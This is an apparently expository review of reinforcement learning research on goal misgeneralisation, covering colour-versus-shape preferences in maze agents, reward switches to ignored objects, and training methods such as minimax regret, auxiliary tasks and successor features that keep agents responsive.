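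The model assumes that an object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. To measure how much error this assumption causes, Brown and Young fitted feature values directly to each agent's choices instead of predicting them from training. The lowest error possible with this method was 0.125. Giving each agent a separate value for every object reduced the error to 0.092, so some agents responded to particular combinations of colour and shape in ways that adding feature values can't reproduce. A version of the model that included combinations of features did worse, with an error of 0.161, but it also left out most of the similarities between features, so it isn't a fair test of whether combinations matter.

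Brown and Young used one training algorithm, one network design and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. Environments where goals don't divide neatly into features may need a different model. Brown and Young also trained each agent with a single random seed, the number that determines a network's initial weights and other random parts of training. Earlier experiments show how much the seed can matter.

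### The yellow gem and the red line

Langosco and colleagues had already tested whether an agent would follow colour or shape. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared at random places in a maze. In the test mazes, they replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. They call this goal misgeneralisation if the designer wanted the agent to collect lines. The training reward fits "go to lines" and "go to yellow things" equally well, so we can't tell from it which the designer wanted.

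*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found that the agent in this test often had no visible red line to choose. The game shrinks its 512×512 image to 64×64 before the agent receives it, so a square in the largest mazes is only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. The gem and the original line were also slightly different shades of yellow.

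The researchers built a simpler version with 5×5 mazes, no dead ends and pure colours, in which the agent could clearly see both shapes. Training one agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which let them train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

The researchers measured how often an agent would touch an object by accident. An agent given a yellow line and an invisible object stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line, so they counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference for it. They also measured how many steps the agents took, because an agent that wanders until it touches something hasn't really made a choice. Trained agents needed about 4 steps on average, and a random agent needed 96.

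Ramanauskas and Şimşek first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which also determined the training levels. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original test, though several had no preference. But when the red line was replaced with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. An agent that cared only about yellow would have chosen the gem both times.

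### Colour channels

The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, which give the amounts of red, green and blue at each pixel. Pure yellow has the maximum amount of red and green and no blue. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using the red channel, the green channel or both, and training doesn't favour any of these.

On a black background, a green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training to an agent that uses only the green channel. A yellow gem has the wrong shape, so this agent goes to the line. An agent that uses only the red channel can't see the green line, so it goes to the gem. An observer might conclude that one agent chooses by shape and the other by colour, although both may be looking for the same shape in different channels.

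By the same reasoning, agents that use the red channel should prefer a red line to a yellow gem, yet few of the first 100 agents did. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the cause was the textured backgrounds, whose colours were not evenly distributed across the three channels. They trained another 100 agents with black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines became much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, roughly equal numbers preferred each, and many had no strong preference.

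If the colour channels alone determined an agent's preferences, we could use its choice between the red and green lines to predict whether it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The two preferences were related, but one explained only 56% of the variation in the other. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape as well as colour.

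A red line on a black background is visible only in the red channel, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected agents trained on it to show no such ambiguity. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half of these agents went for the line and half for the gem. The researchers couldn't explain this. One possibility is that some agents avoided the yellow line because of its green component, since no goal had ever appeared in the green channel during training. The agents trained on the red line chose a red line over a green or blue one more than 80% of the time, which suggests that they actively avoided the other line. The researchers think the agents may have mistaken green and blue lines for walls.

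### What the random seed changes

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is visible in all three channels, so agents can learn the task in more ways. They then gave each agent 11 choices between objects, with 1,000 levels for each choice, and looked for unusual behaviour.

Only one of the 512 agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. One had no colour preference and did well in every test. Searching through so many agents and tests will turn up some oddities by chance, though a strong preference across 1,000 levels is much harder to dismiss that way. One agent seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan, but these preferences were so slight that the researchers dismissed them as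 a statistical artefact.

Image classifiers also vary in this way. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested classifiers that had the same design and nearly the same accuracy but different random seeds. The classifiers differed greatly in how strongly they favoured shape over colour, and even a single network's preference fluctuated during training.

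These findings make it risky to draw conclusions from any one of Brown and Young's agents. The agent that preferred red to diamonds might have had the opposite preference with another seed. Their averages are more reliable because they combine many agents whose training had features in common. Their model makes the same prediction for every agent with the same training history, so it can't account for differences between seeds, which may cause some of its remaining error. To find out how much, they would need to train several agents on each sequence of goals.

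### Why the studies disagree about colour and shape

Brown and Young attribute the stronger influence of shape to a known bias of convolutional networks, the standard design for processing images. They cite Ritter and colleagues, whose classifiers matched objects by shape 68% of the time on one set of pictures and 97% on another. But those classifiers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so the bias may come from the photographs and their labels.

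Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, trained a reinforcement learning agent that processed images with a convolutional network. The agent moved around a simulated room and earned a reward for bumping into the object that matched a one-word instruction. Some words, such as "dax", always went with a black pencil in training, so they could refer to either its colour or its shape. The researchers then asked the agent for a dax and offered it a blue pencil and a black fork. An agent that had also learned eight colour words and eight shape words tended to choose by colour. Agents developed a notable preference for shape only if they had learned 20 shape words and no colour words.

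Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues also doubt that the bias is intrinsic (*Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2018). They tested classifiers on images with reversed brightness, which preserves shapes but changes colours. Networks that were about equally accurate on normal images could perform very differently on the reversed ones.

When colour and shape predict the label equally well, networks usually rely on colour. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained three kinds of network on simple coloured shapes against a black background, and all three relied almost entirely on colour. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained probes to recover colour and shape from inside such networks, and colour was much easier to recover. It had also been easier to recover before training, so networks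 may favour features that their random initial filters already make easy to recover. Feinman and Lake (2018) point out in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* that a network can identify an object's colour from a single pixel but needs many pixels to recognise its shape.

A general bias towards shape therefore doesn't explain Brown and Young's result, but the details of the experiments might.

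| | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals in training | Yellow line | Yellow, red or white line | 12 combinations of colour and shape |
| Width of a maze square | 2–3 pixels in the largest mazes | About 13 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Network | IMPALA design | IMPALA design | Simpler, with three convolutional layers |
| Usual preference | Colour | Depends on colours, background and seed | Shape, on average |

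The size of the objects probably explains much of the original preference for the yellow gem. If an object covers only a few pixels, its colour remains visible but its shape may not. Object size can't explain the results of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, whose agents could see the shapes clearly.

The choice of objects matters too. In Brown and Young's fitted table, a feature's strength is its similarity to itself, which is 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for pluses and rings, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. Shape is stronger on average partly because crosses are so distinctive and black is so weak. For a red diamond, the model predicts a preference for colour over shape. Starting from zero, the predicted value after training is 1.04 for a red plus and 0.60 for a blue diamond. If Brown and Young had tested only diamonds, they might have concluded that colour matters more.

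Colour channels could also have produced some of the agents' preference for shape. The walls and some of the goals were black, so the floor must have been another colour. If it was white, a red cross and a blue cross would look identical in the green channel, as dark crosses on a light floor. An agent that relied on this channel would treat them as the same object and seem to choose by shape alone. On a black floor, the two crosses would appear in different channels.

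The networks may also have contributed, but nobody has trained both designs on the same mazes. Training both with several floor colours and about 100 seeds for each combination would help separate the effects of the network, the colours and chance. With mazes as small as Ramanauskas and Şimşek's, each combination would take about three days on a single graphics processor.

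## What happens when the reward passes to an ignored object

If the reward in the grid game moves from A to B but the board looks the same, the agent's response depends on whether it can detect the change. It can't if its observations leave out the reward and its weights are frozen. If it observes its rewards and has a memory, it could respond even with frozen weights. If the experimenter resumes training, the new reward gradually changes the weights. The agent can fail in all three cases, but for different reasons.

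### When nothing reveals the change

In a simple example, an agent always reaches A by a shortest path. Its network is then frozen, and the reward changes so that B gives +1 and A gives nothing. Touching either object ends the episode. The agent still walks to A, so it earns a reward only if B happens to be on its path.

Two different squares picked at random on the 5×5 board are 3.33 moves apart on average, so the agent crosses an average of 2.33 squares between its start and A. B is equally likely to be on any of the 23 squares that the agent and A don't occupy. The agent therefore hits B in 2.33/23, or about 10%, of episodes. Its average return is 0.096, compared with 0.89 for an agent that heads for B, so its regret is about 0.79.

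The 10% rate applies to an agent whose route doesn't depend on B. An agent left with a slight liking for B crosses it whenever B lies on a shortest path, which happens in 22% of layouts. An agent with an equally slight dislike crosses B only when the only shortest path goes through it, which happens in 1.4% of layouts. In a test of 1,000 episodes, an indifferent agent's rate should fall between about 8% and 12%, so a rate well outside this range is evidence that the agent detects B, but not that it has noticed the new reward.

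A fixed policy cannot detect the change, because each layout looks the same before and after it. A policy would work under either reward only if it always touched B on the way to A. That policy would earn only about 0.75 on average under the original reward, so training on A removes this behaviour.

The low score therefore doesn't show that the agent learned the wrong goal, since it is still maximising exactly the reward it trained on.

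The classification changes if the observation shows which object is rewarded. For example, a lamp beside the board could be green when A is rewarded and red when B is rewarded, and stay green throughout training. The reward rule then includes the lamp and never changes, so turning the lamp red is a distribution shift. If the agent still walks to A, its behaviour fits Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation, even though training gave it no reason to notice the lamp.

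### When the agent can observe its reward

If touching A no longer ended the episode, an agent with a memory could walk to A, receive no reward, and continue to B. It would earn more than 0.75 on average without further training. But training on A alone doesn't teach the agent to do this, because during that training touching A always brought a reward and ended the episode.

The closest experiment uses the agent that followed an "anti-expert" around coloured spheres. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, built this agent to learn from a partner within a single episode. It moves through a simulated 3D landscape with hills and obstacles. Each episode has a new hidden order for visiting the spheres, which can be followed forwards or backwards. The agent gets +1 for its first sphere and for each correct sphere after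 that. It gets −1 for a wrong sphere, which becomes the new starting point. With five spheres, a random guess at the order has a 1 in 12 chance of being right.

The scoring rule never changes, but the rewarded order changes in every episode, so the agent has to work it out each time. The agent has a memory and observes its own rewards. During training, a partner that knew the order accompanied the agent part of the time, and the agent learned to follow the partner and to repeat the route after the partner had gone.

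Bhoopchand and colleagues found that the agent copied bad demonstrations too. When the partner led correctly for 900 steps and then incorrectly for 900, the agent kept following it. When the partner demonstrated a wrong route and then vanished, the agent kept repeating that route alone. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues tested the agent in 100 episodes with each kind of partner. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1, but with the anti-expert, which always went to a wrong sphere next, this agent kept collecting penalties and scored far worse.

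Bhoopchand and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training. Following them would rarely have led to a penalty, so the agent had little chance to learn to stop following when it was penalized. Like object B, its own reward was something the agent could observe but seldom needed while it had a partner to follow.

In an easier version of the task, with four spheres on flat ground and no obstacles, the agent first learned to follow the partner, then to remember the route, and finally to find the correct order by trial and error without the partner's help. By the end it used the correct order more efficiently than the partner did. So this kind of network can learn to use its rewards to test guesses. The agent in the anti-expert tests never reached that stage, because its training adjusted the difficulty of the worlds to keep the partner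 useful. Pairing the easier version's agent with an anti-expert would make an interesting comparison.

Another way to inform an agent is to give it the goal as an input. In *Learn Goal-Conditioned Policy with Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent in a gridworld received the colour of the room it should reach. It trained on blue, green and orange rooms, and could then also reach a magenta one. Unlike the lamp that was always green, this input varied during training, so the agent could learn to use it.

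### Wrong goal or missing ability

Shah and colleagues' label for the spheres agent's failure, goal misgeneralisation, may be too strong. Their definition requires the agent to be capable of the intended goal, which here means noticing the penalties and then finding the right order. But Bhoopchand and colleagues report that the agent could not solve the task when the partner was absent from the start, and the capabilities Shah and colleagues list for it are traversing the environment and imitating another agent. The label would fit if a little training with unreliable partners taught the agent to experiment, but if that took as long as training a new agent, the failure would be at least partly one of capability.

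The same dispute arises on the grid if the network can't detect B. Suppose the lamp turns red and the agent walks to A. One can argue that this is goal misgeneralisation because the agent navigates well but ends up at the wrong object, which is enough to meet the definition in Langosco and colleagues. People affected by the agent's behaviour may also care little about what its inner layers encode. And if training on A removed the information about B, the failure to detect B and the pursuit of A have the same cause, so it seems artificial to blame only one of them.

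But a wrong goal and a missing ability can be quite distinct. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant books flights for a customer called Alice by weighing the cost, the number of stops and whether the flight is at night. Alice's own weights are −1, −5 and −3, but weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain her past bookings equally well. An assistant that learns the second set will choose expensive night flights. It has the wrong goal, and changing two weights would correct it. However, no choice of weights would make it pick the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because it has no feature for that, so Shah and colleagues say it is not capable of that task.

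A deep network is harder to classify, because further training can build the missing feature. The two kinds of failure also overlap somewhat. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose targets and then estimate whether they can reach them. A good estimate requires the agent to understand its own abilities and also stops it from favouring bad targets, so improving the estimates reduces both kinds of failure.

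In practice, the answer matters mainly because it affects how to fix the agent. An agent that can't detect B may need a better sensor as well as a new reward.

### Hazards that look like something safe

Sometimes the agent's observation lacks the information it needs. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem in two simple games. In Catcher, the agent learns to move a paddle underneath falling fruit. After training, some of the fruit on the right side of the screen is "bad", and the agent loses 100 points if the paddle is directly under it. The agent receives only the positions of the paddle and the fruit, so it can't tell good fruit from bad.

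In a version of FlappyBird, the agent learns to fly high and swoop down through gaps between pipes. Some pipes are later made of copper, and the agent loses 100 points for flying high near them. The agent can't observe the material. It keeps flying the way it learned to, and its average reward is about −319, compared with 13 when an expert chooses every action.

The two definitions classify this case differently. The agent flies capably and appears to pursue "fly high", which satisfies the definition in Langosco and colleagues if the intended reward always included the penalty for copper. Under the definition in Shah and colleagues, it is a capability failure, because tuning cannot make the agent treat two identical inputs differently. Further training could at best teach it a compromise, such as flying low near every pipe. The example also shows that an agent with a capability failure can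 move skilfully and still lose a lot of reward.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues kept the agent's policy unchanged and trained a second model to predict its blind spots, the situations where it would make serious mistakes, so that the agent could ask an expert for help there. This second model learned from a simulated expert that either corrected the agent's mistakes or demonstrated the task. One bad outcome is enough to mark a situation as a blind spot, but a situation with many good outcomes may still be one, because the agent may not yet have encountered the dangerous version.

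The agent's reward depended heavily on the kind of feedback used to train the model. With a lenient expert, who objected only to serious mistakes in FlappyBird, a model trained on corrections raised the average reward from −316 to −125, and the agent asked for help 14% of the time. One version that used demonstrations scored −373, worse than never asking. The expert had flown low in the demonstrations but then approved the agent's different actions at the start of the flight, so the model treated these early situations as safe and the agent flew high without asking for help.

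This method relies on blind spots correlating with something the agent can observe, such as the right-hand side of the screen in Catcher. The grid has no such clue, because if B became an invisible hazard, it would be equally likely to be on any free square. A model could only flag every free square as risky. The agent would hit B about 10% of the time, and changing its route wouldn't help, because a shortest path already crosses as few squares as possible.

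### What retraining can reveal

If B is visible, an experimenter can apply the tuning test by retraining a copy of the agent to reach B and comparing its learning speed with a fresh network's. But the trained agent can already move around the board, so it may learn faster even if it starts with no information about B.

Other differences favour the fresh network. If touching either object ends the episode, a fresh network that moves at random reaches B before A in half of its episodes. The trained agent does so in only 10%, so it starts with a fifth as many rewarded episodes to learn from.

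Confidence in the old goal can slow learning even more. Return to the one-decision game, in which the agent steps left or right and the weights w_A and w_B determine how it responds to the two objects. The return is now 1 for a step towards B. A and B are on the same side half of the time, so an agent that always steps towards A succeeds in 50% of episodes. If w_B is zero, the average update to it is proportional to

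σ′(w_A) = σ(w_A)(1 − σ(w_A))

This is 0.25 for a fresh agent with w_A = 0, and about 0.0025 for a trained agent with w_A = 6. The average update to w_A is zero at first, since stepping towards A is right as often as it is wrong. The trained agent's success rate therefore stays near 50% for a long time. When updates are small, it needs about 37 times as many updates as the fresh agent to reach a success rate of 88%. If its first training had stopped at w_A = 2, it would need only 1.6 times as many.

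Yet this agent receives B's side directly as an input, so it has no perceptual problem. In the earlier example with two weights in sequence, a very weak response to B slowed learning by a factor of four to six, and confidence in A can slow it even more. This second effect should be smaller in practice, because many training set-ups reward the agent for keeping its actions somewhat unpredictable. Still, slow relearning alone doesn't show that the network can't detect B.

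A better comparison uses two copies of the same trained agent. One learns to reach B and the other to reach C, an object that never appeared in the original training. Both start with the same navigation skills and the same expectation of reward from A. A stays on the board for both, and the experimenter swaps the appearances of B and C between runs in case one is easier to see. Choice tests and probes can help explain any difference between the copies.

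| Test | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A and see whether the agent visits B more often than it would by accident | The agent detects B and responds to it | The agent may detect B and be indifferent |
| Train a probe to locate B from the network's activations | The activations contain B's position | A more powerful probe might find it |
| Compare relearning on B with learning on C | Faster learning on B suggests that useful features survived | The network may detect both objects equally well, or neither |

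A probe may detect B in the agent's internal representations even when the agent is slow to learn that B is now rewarded. In that case, relearning is probably slow because the agent still pursues A or explores too little.

### Switching the rewarded object

Blakeman and Mareschal (2020), in *Selective Particle Attention*, tested a switch close to the one from A to B. In their video game, the agent moves a block left and right along the bottom of the screen while objects of various shapes and colours fall from the top. Catching one shape gives a reward of +1, and catching any other gives nothing. After 1,000 episodes, they changed the rewarded object without warning and trained the agent for another 1,000.

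The agent uses VGG-16, an image classifier already trained on photographs, to convert each screen image into 512 feature maps. VGG-16's weights stay frozen, and the agent learns how much attention to give each map. It keeps 250 guesses about which features are useful. From time to time it checks how well each guess predicts the return, copies the guesses that predict well and drops those that predict badly. It also redraws about 1% of the guesses to favour the features most active on the screen. The average of all the guesses determines its attention, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm chooses the actions.

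When the rewarded object changed, this agent's score fell sharply, but it stayed above the level of an untrained agent and then recovered. A second agent, which used a random subset of the features, fell to the untrained level and recovered slowly. A third gave equal attention to all 512 features and never learned even the first game, so its failure after the switch is not evidence about ignored objects. Blakeman and Mareschal ran each version with five random seeds.

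The result supports the idea that an agent can adapt faster if it only has to choose among existing features. Training on the first object could not erase the features for the second, because VGG-16 was frozen, but the agent could still neglect them. Copying good guesses never brings back a feature that no remaining guess includes, so the agent depends on the redrawn 1% to rediscover it. An agent on the grid similarly needs an occasional accidental step onto B.

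In another test, every object in the game looked the same and gave a reward, and after 1,000 episodes all of them changed shape and colour. The agent's score dropped only slightly and recovered quickly. The agent's skill at catching falling objects evidently carried over, which suggests that much of the difficulty in the first test probably came from working out which object now gave the reward.

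Blakeman and Mareschal also showed that the attention system can respond to a new reward while the rest of the agent is frozen. They gave the agent three images at a time, from categories such as leopards, faces and footballs, and changed the rewarded category every 50 trials. After training, they fixed all the network weights and let only the attention change. On the category combination they show in detail, the agent performed almost as well as an ideal observer that always chooses the last category to be rewarded. However, all three categories had been rewarded at times during training, unlike B, which had never been rewarded.

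The falling-object game lacks a comparison with a fresh agent trained on the second object from the beginning. Without it, we can't tell whether experience with the first object helped or hindered learning about the second. Repeating the switch with a network that learns its own visual features would also be useful, since only such a network could lose the features for the second object.

Brown and Young trained that kind of network on one goal and then another, and old preferences often survived the second stage. A retrained agent that reliably reaches B may therefore still be drawn to A in a new situation. Their mazes would suit a direct test, in which the first goal and a distractor swap roles. The post *can we change the goals of a toy rl agent* describes training an agent further on several new rewards in the survival game Craftax, to look for weights that determine which goal it pursues.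 Most of those rewards were for tasks that had already earned the agent something, so these experiments don't test what happens with an ignored object either.

Other methods are meant to limit what the agent has to relearn. *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning* (2018) separates a model of how the environment changes from a model of its rewards. If only the reward changes, the agent can keep the first model and relearn the reward, the values and the policy. This works for B only if the shared representation includes B. In *Universal Successor Features for Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent learns what it will encounter separately from how much each thing is worth. The experimenters replaced 12 goal squares in a gridworld with 12 new ones after 48,000 steps, and the method helped under several ways of assigning reward. But those goals were places on the map,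 which an agent has to represent to navigate at all.

An agent could also learn about its surroundings before it receives any reward. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) reviews methods of this kind. One of them, VISR, learns features and skills without reward, then needs only brief exposure to a new reward to work out which features that reward depends on. But the experiments complete a separate reward-free phase before introducing a task. The review finds no established case of a single agent that keeps learning about things that don't yet matter, retains what it learned within a limited memory, and uses it when one of those things starts to bring reward unannounced.

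Even such an agent could do lasting damage before it adapted, as the tree-chopping agent did. This is because each new action is a test of what it has learned so far, as *More examples of goal misgeneralization* points out.

### Continuous control

Almost all of this evidence comes from agents that choose among a few separate actions. The exception is the spheres agent, which outputs five numbers between −1 and 1 at each step to control moving, turning, looking up or down, and jumping or crouching. It trained with maximum a posteriori policy optimisation, an algorithm for continuous control, so the failure to respond to penalties isn't limited to gridworlds. But that experiment replaced a reliable partner with a misleading one rather than moving the reward from one object to another. No published study appears to have run the same object switch in both a gridworld and continuous control.

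The results would probably differ if the agent could move freely instead of on a grid. Suppose it moves in a 5 m by 5 m arena and touches an object by coming within 25 cm of its centre. If it walks straight to A, it will touch a randomly placed B roughly 5% of the time, half the rate on the grid. If it must come within 10 cm, the rate falls to about 2%. A confident agent would then find the new reward less often and should adapt more slowly, even if it can detect B reliably.

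In continuous tasks, a trained agent might instead reach B far sooner than a fresh network, even with no useful features for B. Learning to control a body takes much of the training in many of these tasks, and the agent keeps that skill when the reward changes. Comparing B with an unfamiliar object C would be even more important here than on the grid, because both copies of the agent would already be able to move.

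## Training methods that keep agents responsive to other objects

Training can prepare an agent for changes in its environment or its reward, but each kind of change requires different training. If objects will only move or become more common, the agent needs practice in levels where its shortcut fails. If the reward may shift to another object, the agent needs an incentive to track that object before it yields any reward.

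### Levels where the shortcut fails

Langosco and colleagues prevented much of the failure in CoinRun by placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. They could do this because they knew which shortcut the agent would take. Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked for a training method that doesn't need this knowledge. They sorted levels by whether the proxy goal and the true goal require different behaviour. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal, so training on that level can't discourage the proxy goal. In a C-distinguishing level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true return by more than C.

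Suppose distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of the levels the agent meets later. Let V(π) be the average true return of policy π, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let V* be the highest average that any policy could earn. The paper's first theorem concerns training that gets within ε of V*. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy that is optimal for the proxy in the later levels and satisfies both

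V(π) ≥ V* − ε in training

V(π) < V* − βC later

Pursuing the proxy causes no loss in non-distinguishing levels and a loss of at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so the average loss in training is at most α.

Suppose the agent always starts in the bottom left corner of the 5×5 grid. A is in the top right corner in 999 of every 1,000 training levels and on some other random square in the rest. An agent that always takes the same shortest route to the top right corner usually misses A in the rare levels, where its return averages 0.60 below the best possible. This lowers its average training return by only 0.0006, from 0.6985 to 0.6979. If A is never in the corner after training, the agent's average return is 0.60 below the best possible.

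The theorem shows only that such a policy can pass for a well-trained one. It doesn't say how likely training is to produce it.

The second theorem is about regret. Instead of maximising the average return, minimax regret training looks for the policy whose regret is lowest in the worst case:

minimise over π: the maximum over Λ of G(π; Λ)

Here Λ is any mixture of levels, and G is the average regret of π in that mixture. The policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy could be optimal in all of them, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, so V(π) ≥ V* − ε in every mixture of the levels, however rare some of them were in training. The agent that always walks to the corner is far from the minimum, because it has a regret of 1 when A is beside the starting square and off its route.

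The guarantee weakens if the agent can't observe everything relevant, because there may then be no policy that is optimal in every level. It also holds only for levels the adversary could have chosen and for a fixed reward function. If only A is rewarded, ignoring B causes no regret in any level, so minimax regret training gives the agent no incentive to keep track of B in case the reward moves there.

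### A program that picks the training levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues approximated minimax regret with an adversary, a program that keeps choosing levels where the current agent has high regret. The agent learns by PPO as usual. They tested two versions of the adversary.

Prioritized level replay (PLR) stores the 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret. In some rounds, it draws new levels from the training mixture and runs the agent in them, without training it, to estimate its regret. In other rounds, it trains the agent on stored levels and updates their estimates.

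ACCEL does the same but also makes altered copies of the levels it has just used for training. Each copy has 12 random edits, such as adding a wall or moving the starting position. In the main experiments, these edits could produce many variations of a distinguishing level but could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

Both versions require the best possible return in each level, which is usually unknown. The highest return the agent has earned in that level serves as a practical estimate. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the exact value with a search algorithm, which is feasible only in simple games.

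In three maze games on a 13×13 grid, they compared these methods with ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mixture. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹ and then tested every agent on distinguishing levels.

| Game | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese on a random square | About 10% |
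| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, ordinary training produced agents that pursued the proxy by going to the corner, fetching the dish or collecting too many keys. Regret-based training usually worked with much smaller shares. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some did at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every share tested, down to 10⁻⁵. At that share, an agent trained for 200 million steps, in runs of 128 steps per level, meets only about 16 distinguishing levels out of about 1.6 million. ACCEL could keep these and fill its store with variations of them.

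The dish game is the closest to the problem of an ignored object, because the agent could learn to follow the dish and disregard the cheese. The researchers deliberately made the dish more noticeable by showing it in six of the observation's grids of zeros and ones and the cheese in only one. When each had one grid, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small shares. The extra dish grids made ordinarily trained agents much more likely to follow the dish, an effect that resembles overshadowing in animals, but made little difference to agents trained with the regret-based methods.

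Training for longer, a simpler remedy, helped a little. In the dish game, with a share of 10⁻³, ordinary training gradually stopped producing the wrong behaviour after 200 million steps. At lower shares, ordinary training was still less robust after 1,500 million steps than most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

### Where minimax regret still fails

The adversary can train the agent only on the kinds of levels it finds. When the training mixture contained no distinguishing levels, PLR and the main version of ACCEL had none to store or copy. A version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese anywhere, or change the numbers of keys and chests, still succeeded. The designer can allow such edits without knowing the proxy, but must include the cheese's position among the things that can change.

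Poor estimates of regret can also lead the adversary to choose less useful levels. In the keys and chests game, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. Suppose the agent could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one. If it opens one again, its estimated regret is zero, so the adversary drops the level even though the agent could still learn a lot from it. The estimate is least reliable in the levels that matter most, those with few chests, because high scores are hard to reach by chance there.

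When Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed the cheese at 122 different positions in the same maze, some agents that did well overall still failed at a few of them.

Having the adversary choose levels where the agent earns the lowest return fails because the lowest returns come from impossible levels. In the corner game, the cheese was unreachable in about 18% of the ordinary levels. An adversary that minimised return filled about 80% of its store with such levels in most of the tests, and its agents didn't even learn to do well with the cheese in the corner. The agent has zero regret on an impossible level, so a regret-based adversary soon discards it.

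Minimax regret also requires the reward to be correct in rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this as an assumption and acknowledge that designers may get the reward wrong in unusual cases. Regret-based training could make such a mistake worse. Suppose a bug rewards the mouse for taking the dish whenever the cheese is somewhere else. If the cheese and dish are apart in only one level in 10,000, the bug may hardly affect ordinary training. But an agent that correctly goes to the cheese has high regret in those levels, so the adversary will choose them until the agent learns to take the dish.

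### Extra predictions and extra goals

To prepare an agent for a reward on B, training has to make B's position useful for something. An auxiliary task does this by giving the network something else to predict. The prediction has its own output layers but shares the earlier layers with the policy or value estimate, so training on either one adjusts the shared layers. In the earlier example with two weights in sequence, training the network to predict which side B was on would increase u, the network's response to B, while v could stay at zero. The agent would still ignore B but could quickly learn to use B's position once B was rewarded.

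Wang and colleagues tested eight auxiliary tasks in the maze experiment described earlier, where they froze a network's representation and then moved the goal, trying all 173 possible goal squares. For ordinary ReLU networks, whose frozen features had often slowed learning, the most helpful task was estimating the value of each action for five imaginary goals, one in each corner and one in the centre. Predicting the reward and reconstructing the input image generally did not help.

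The imaginary goals were places in the maze, like the later goals, so choosing them required some idea of what the agent would have to do next. Switching to the sparser type of unit required no such guess and had a larger effect than any auxiliary task. For ReLU networks, randomly shifting the images during training worked about as well as a more elaborate method that trained the network to represent successive moments similarly. These general measures may not help with B, because the experiment tested places rather than objects.

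Goal-conditioned training goes further by training the agent to pursue several goals. The policy becomes π(a | s, g), where the extra input g specifies the current goal. On the grid, A might carry the reward in half the episodes and B in the other half, with g indicating which. To do well, the agent must be able to find both. If the reward later moves from A to B, the designer changes g and the agent needs no further training.

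The method needs a correct reward for every goal used in training and the right value of g after training. The input also has to vary, unlike the lamp, which was always green. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention that Starace (2023) described the task to the agent in ordinary language to influence which goal it learned, but an agent could learn to ignore a description that never changes.

Making B the goal very rarely may not be enough either. If g specifies B in one episode out of 1,000, "always go to A" is a proxy goal that loses at most 0.001 of the average return. The first theorem then applies if g is treated as part of the level. In principle, an adversary could help by choosing more episodes with B as the goal, because an agent that walks to A in those episodes has a regret of about 0.79. This would combine minimax regret with goal-conditioned training, but the designer would still have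 to include B among the goals.

### Successor features

Successor features separate what an agent will encounter from how much it is worth. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward for each step as

r = φ · w

The list φ records the relevant events in that step, and w gives the value of each. For a policy π, the successor features are the discounted totals of these events that the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s:

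ψ(s, a) = expected value of φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …

The expected return is then ψ(s, a) · w. If the reward changes, the agent only has to learn the new w to recalculate the value of every policy it already knows.

Suppose touching either object ends the episode, and φ has one entry for touching A and another for touching B. During training, w = (1, 0). If the reward moves to B, w becomes (0, 1). But if φ has an entry only for A, touching B gives φ = 0, so φ · w is 0 for every possible w. The agent then can't represent the reward for touching B, however many times it receives it.

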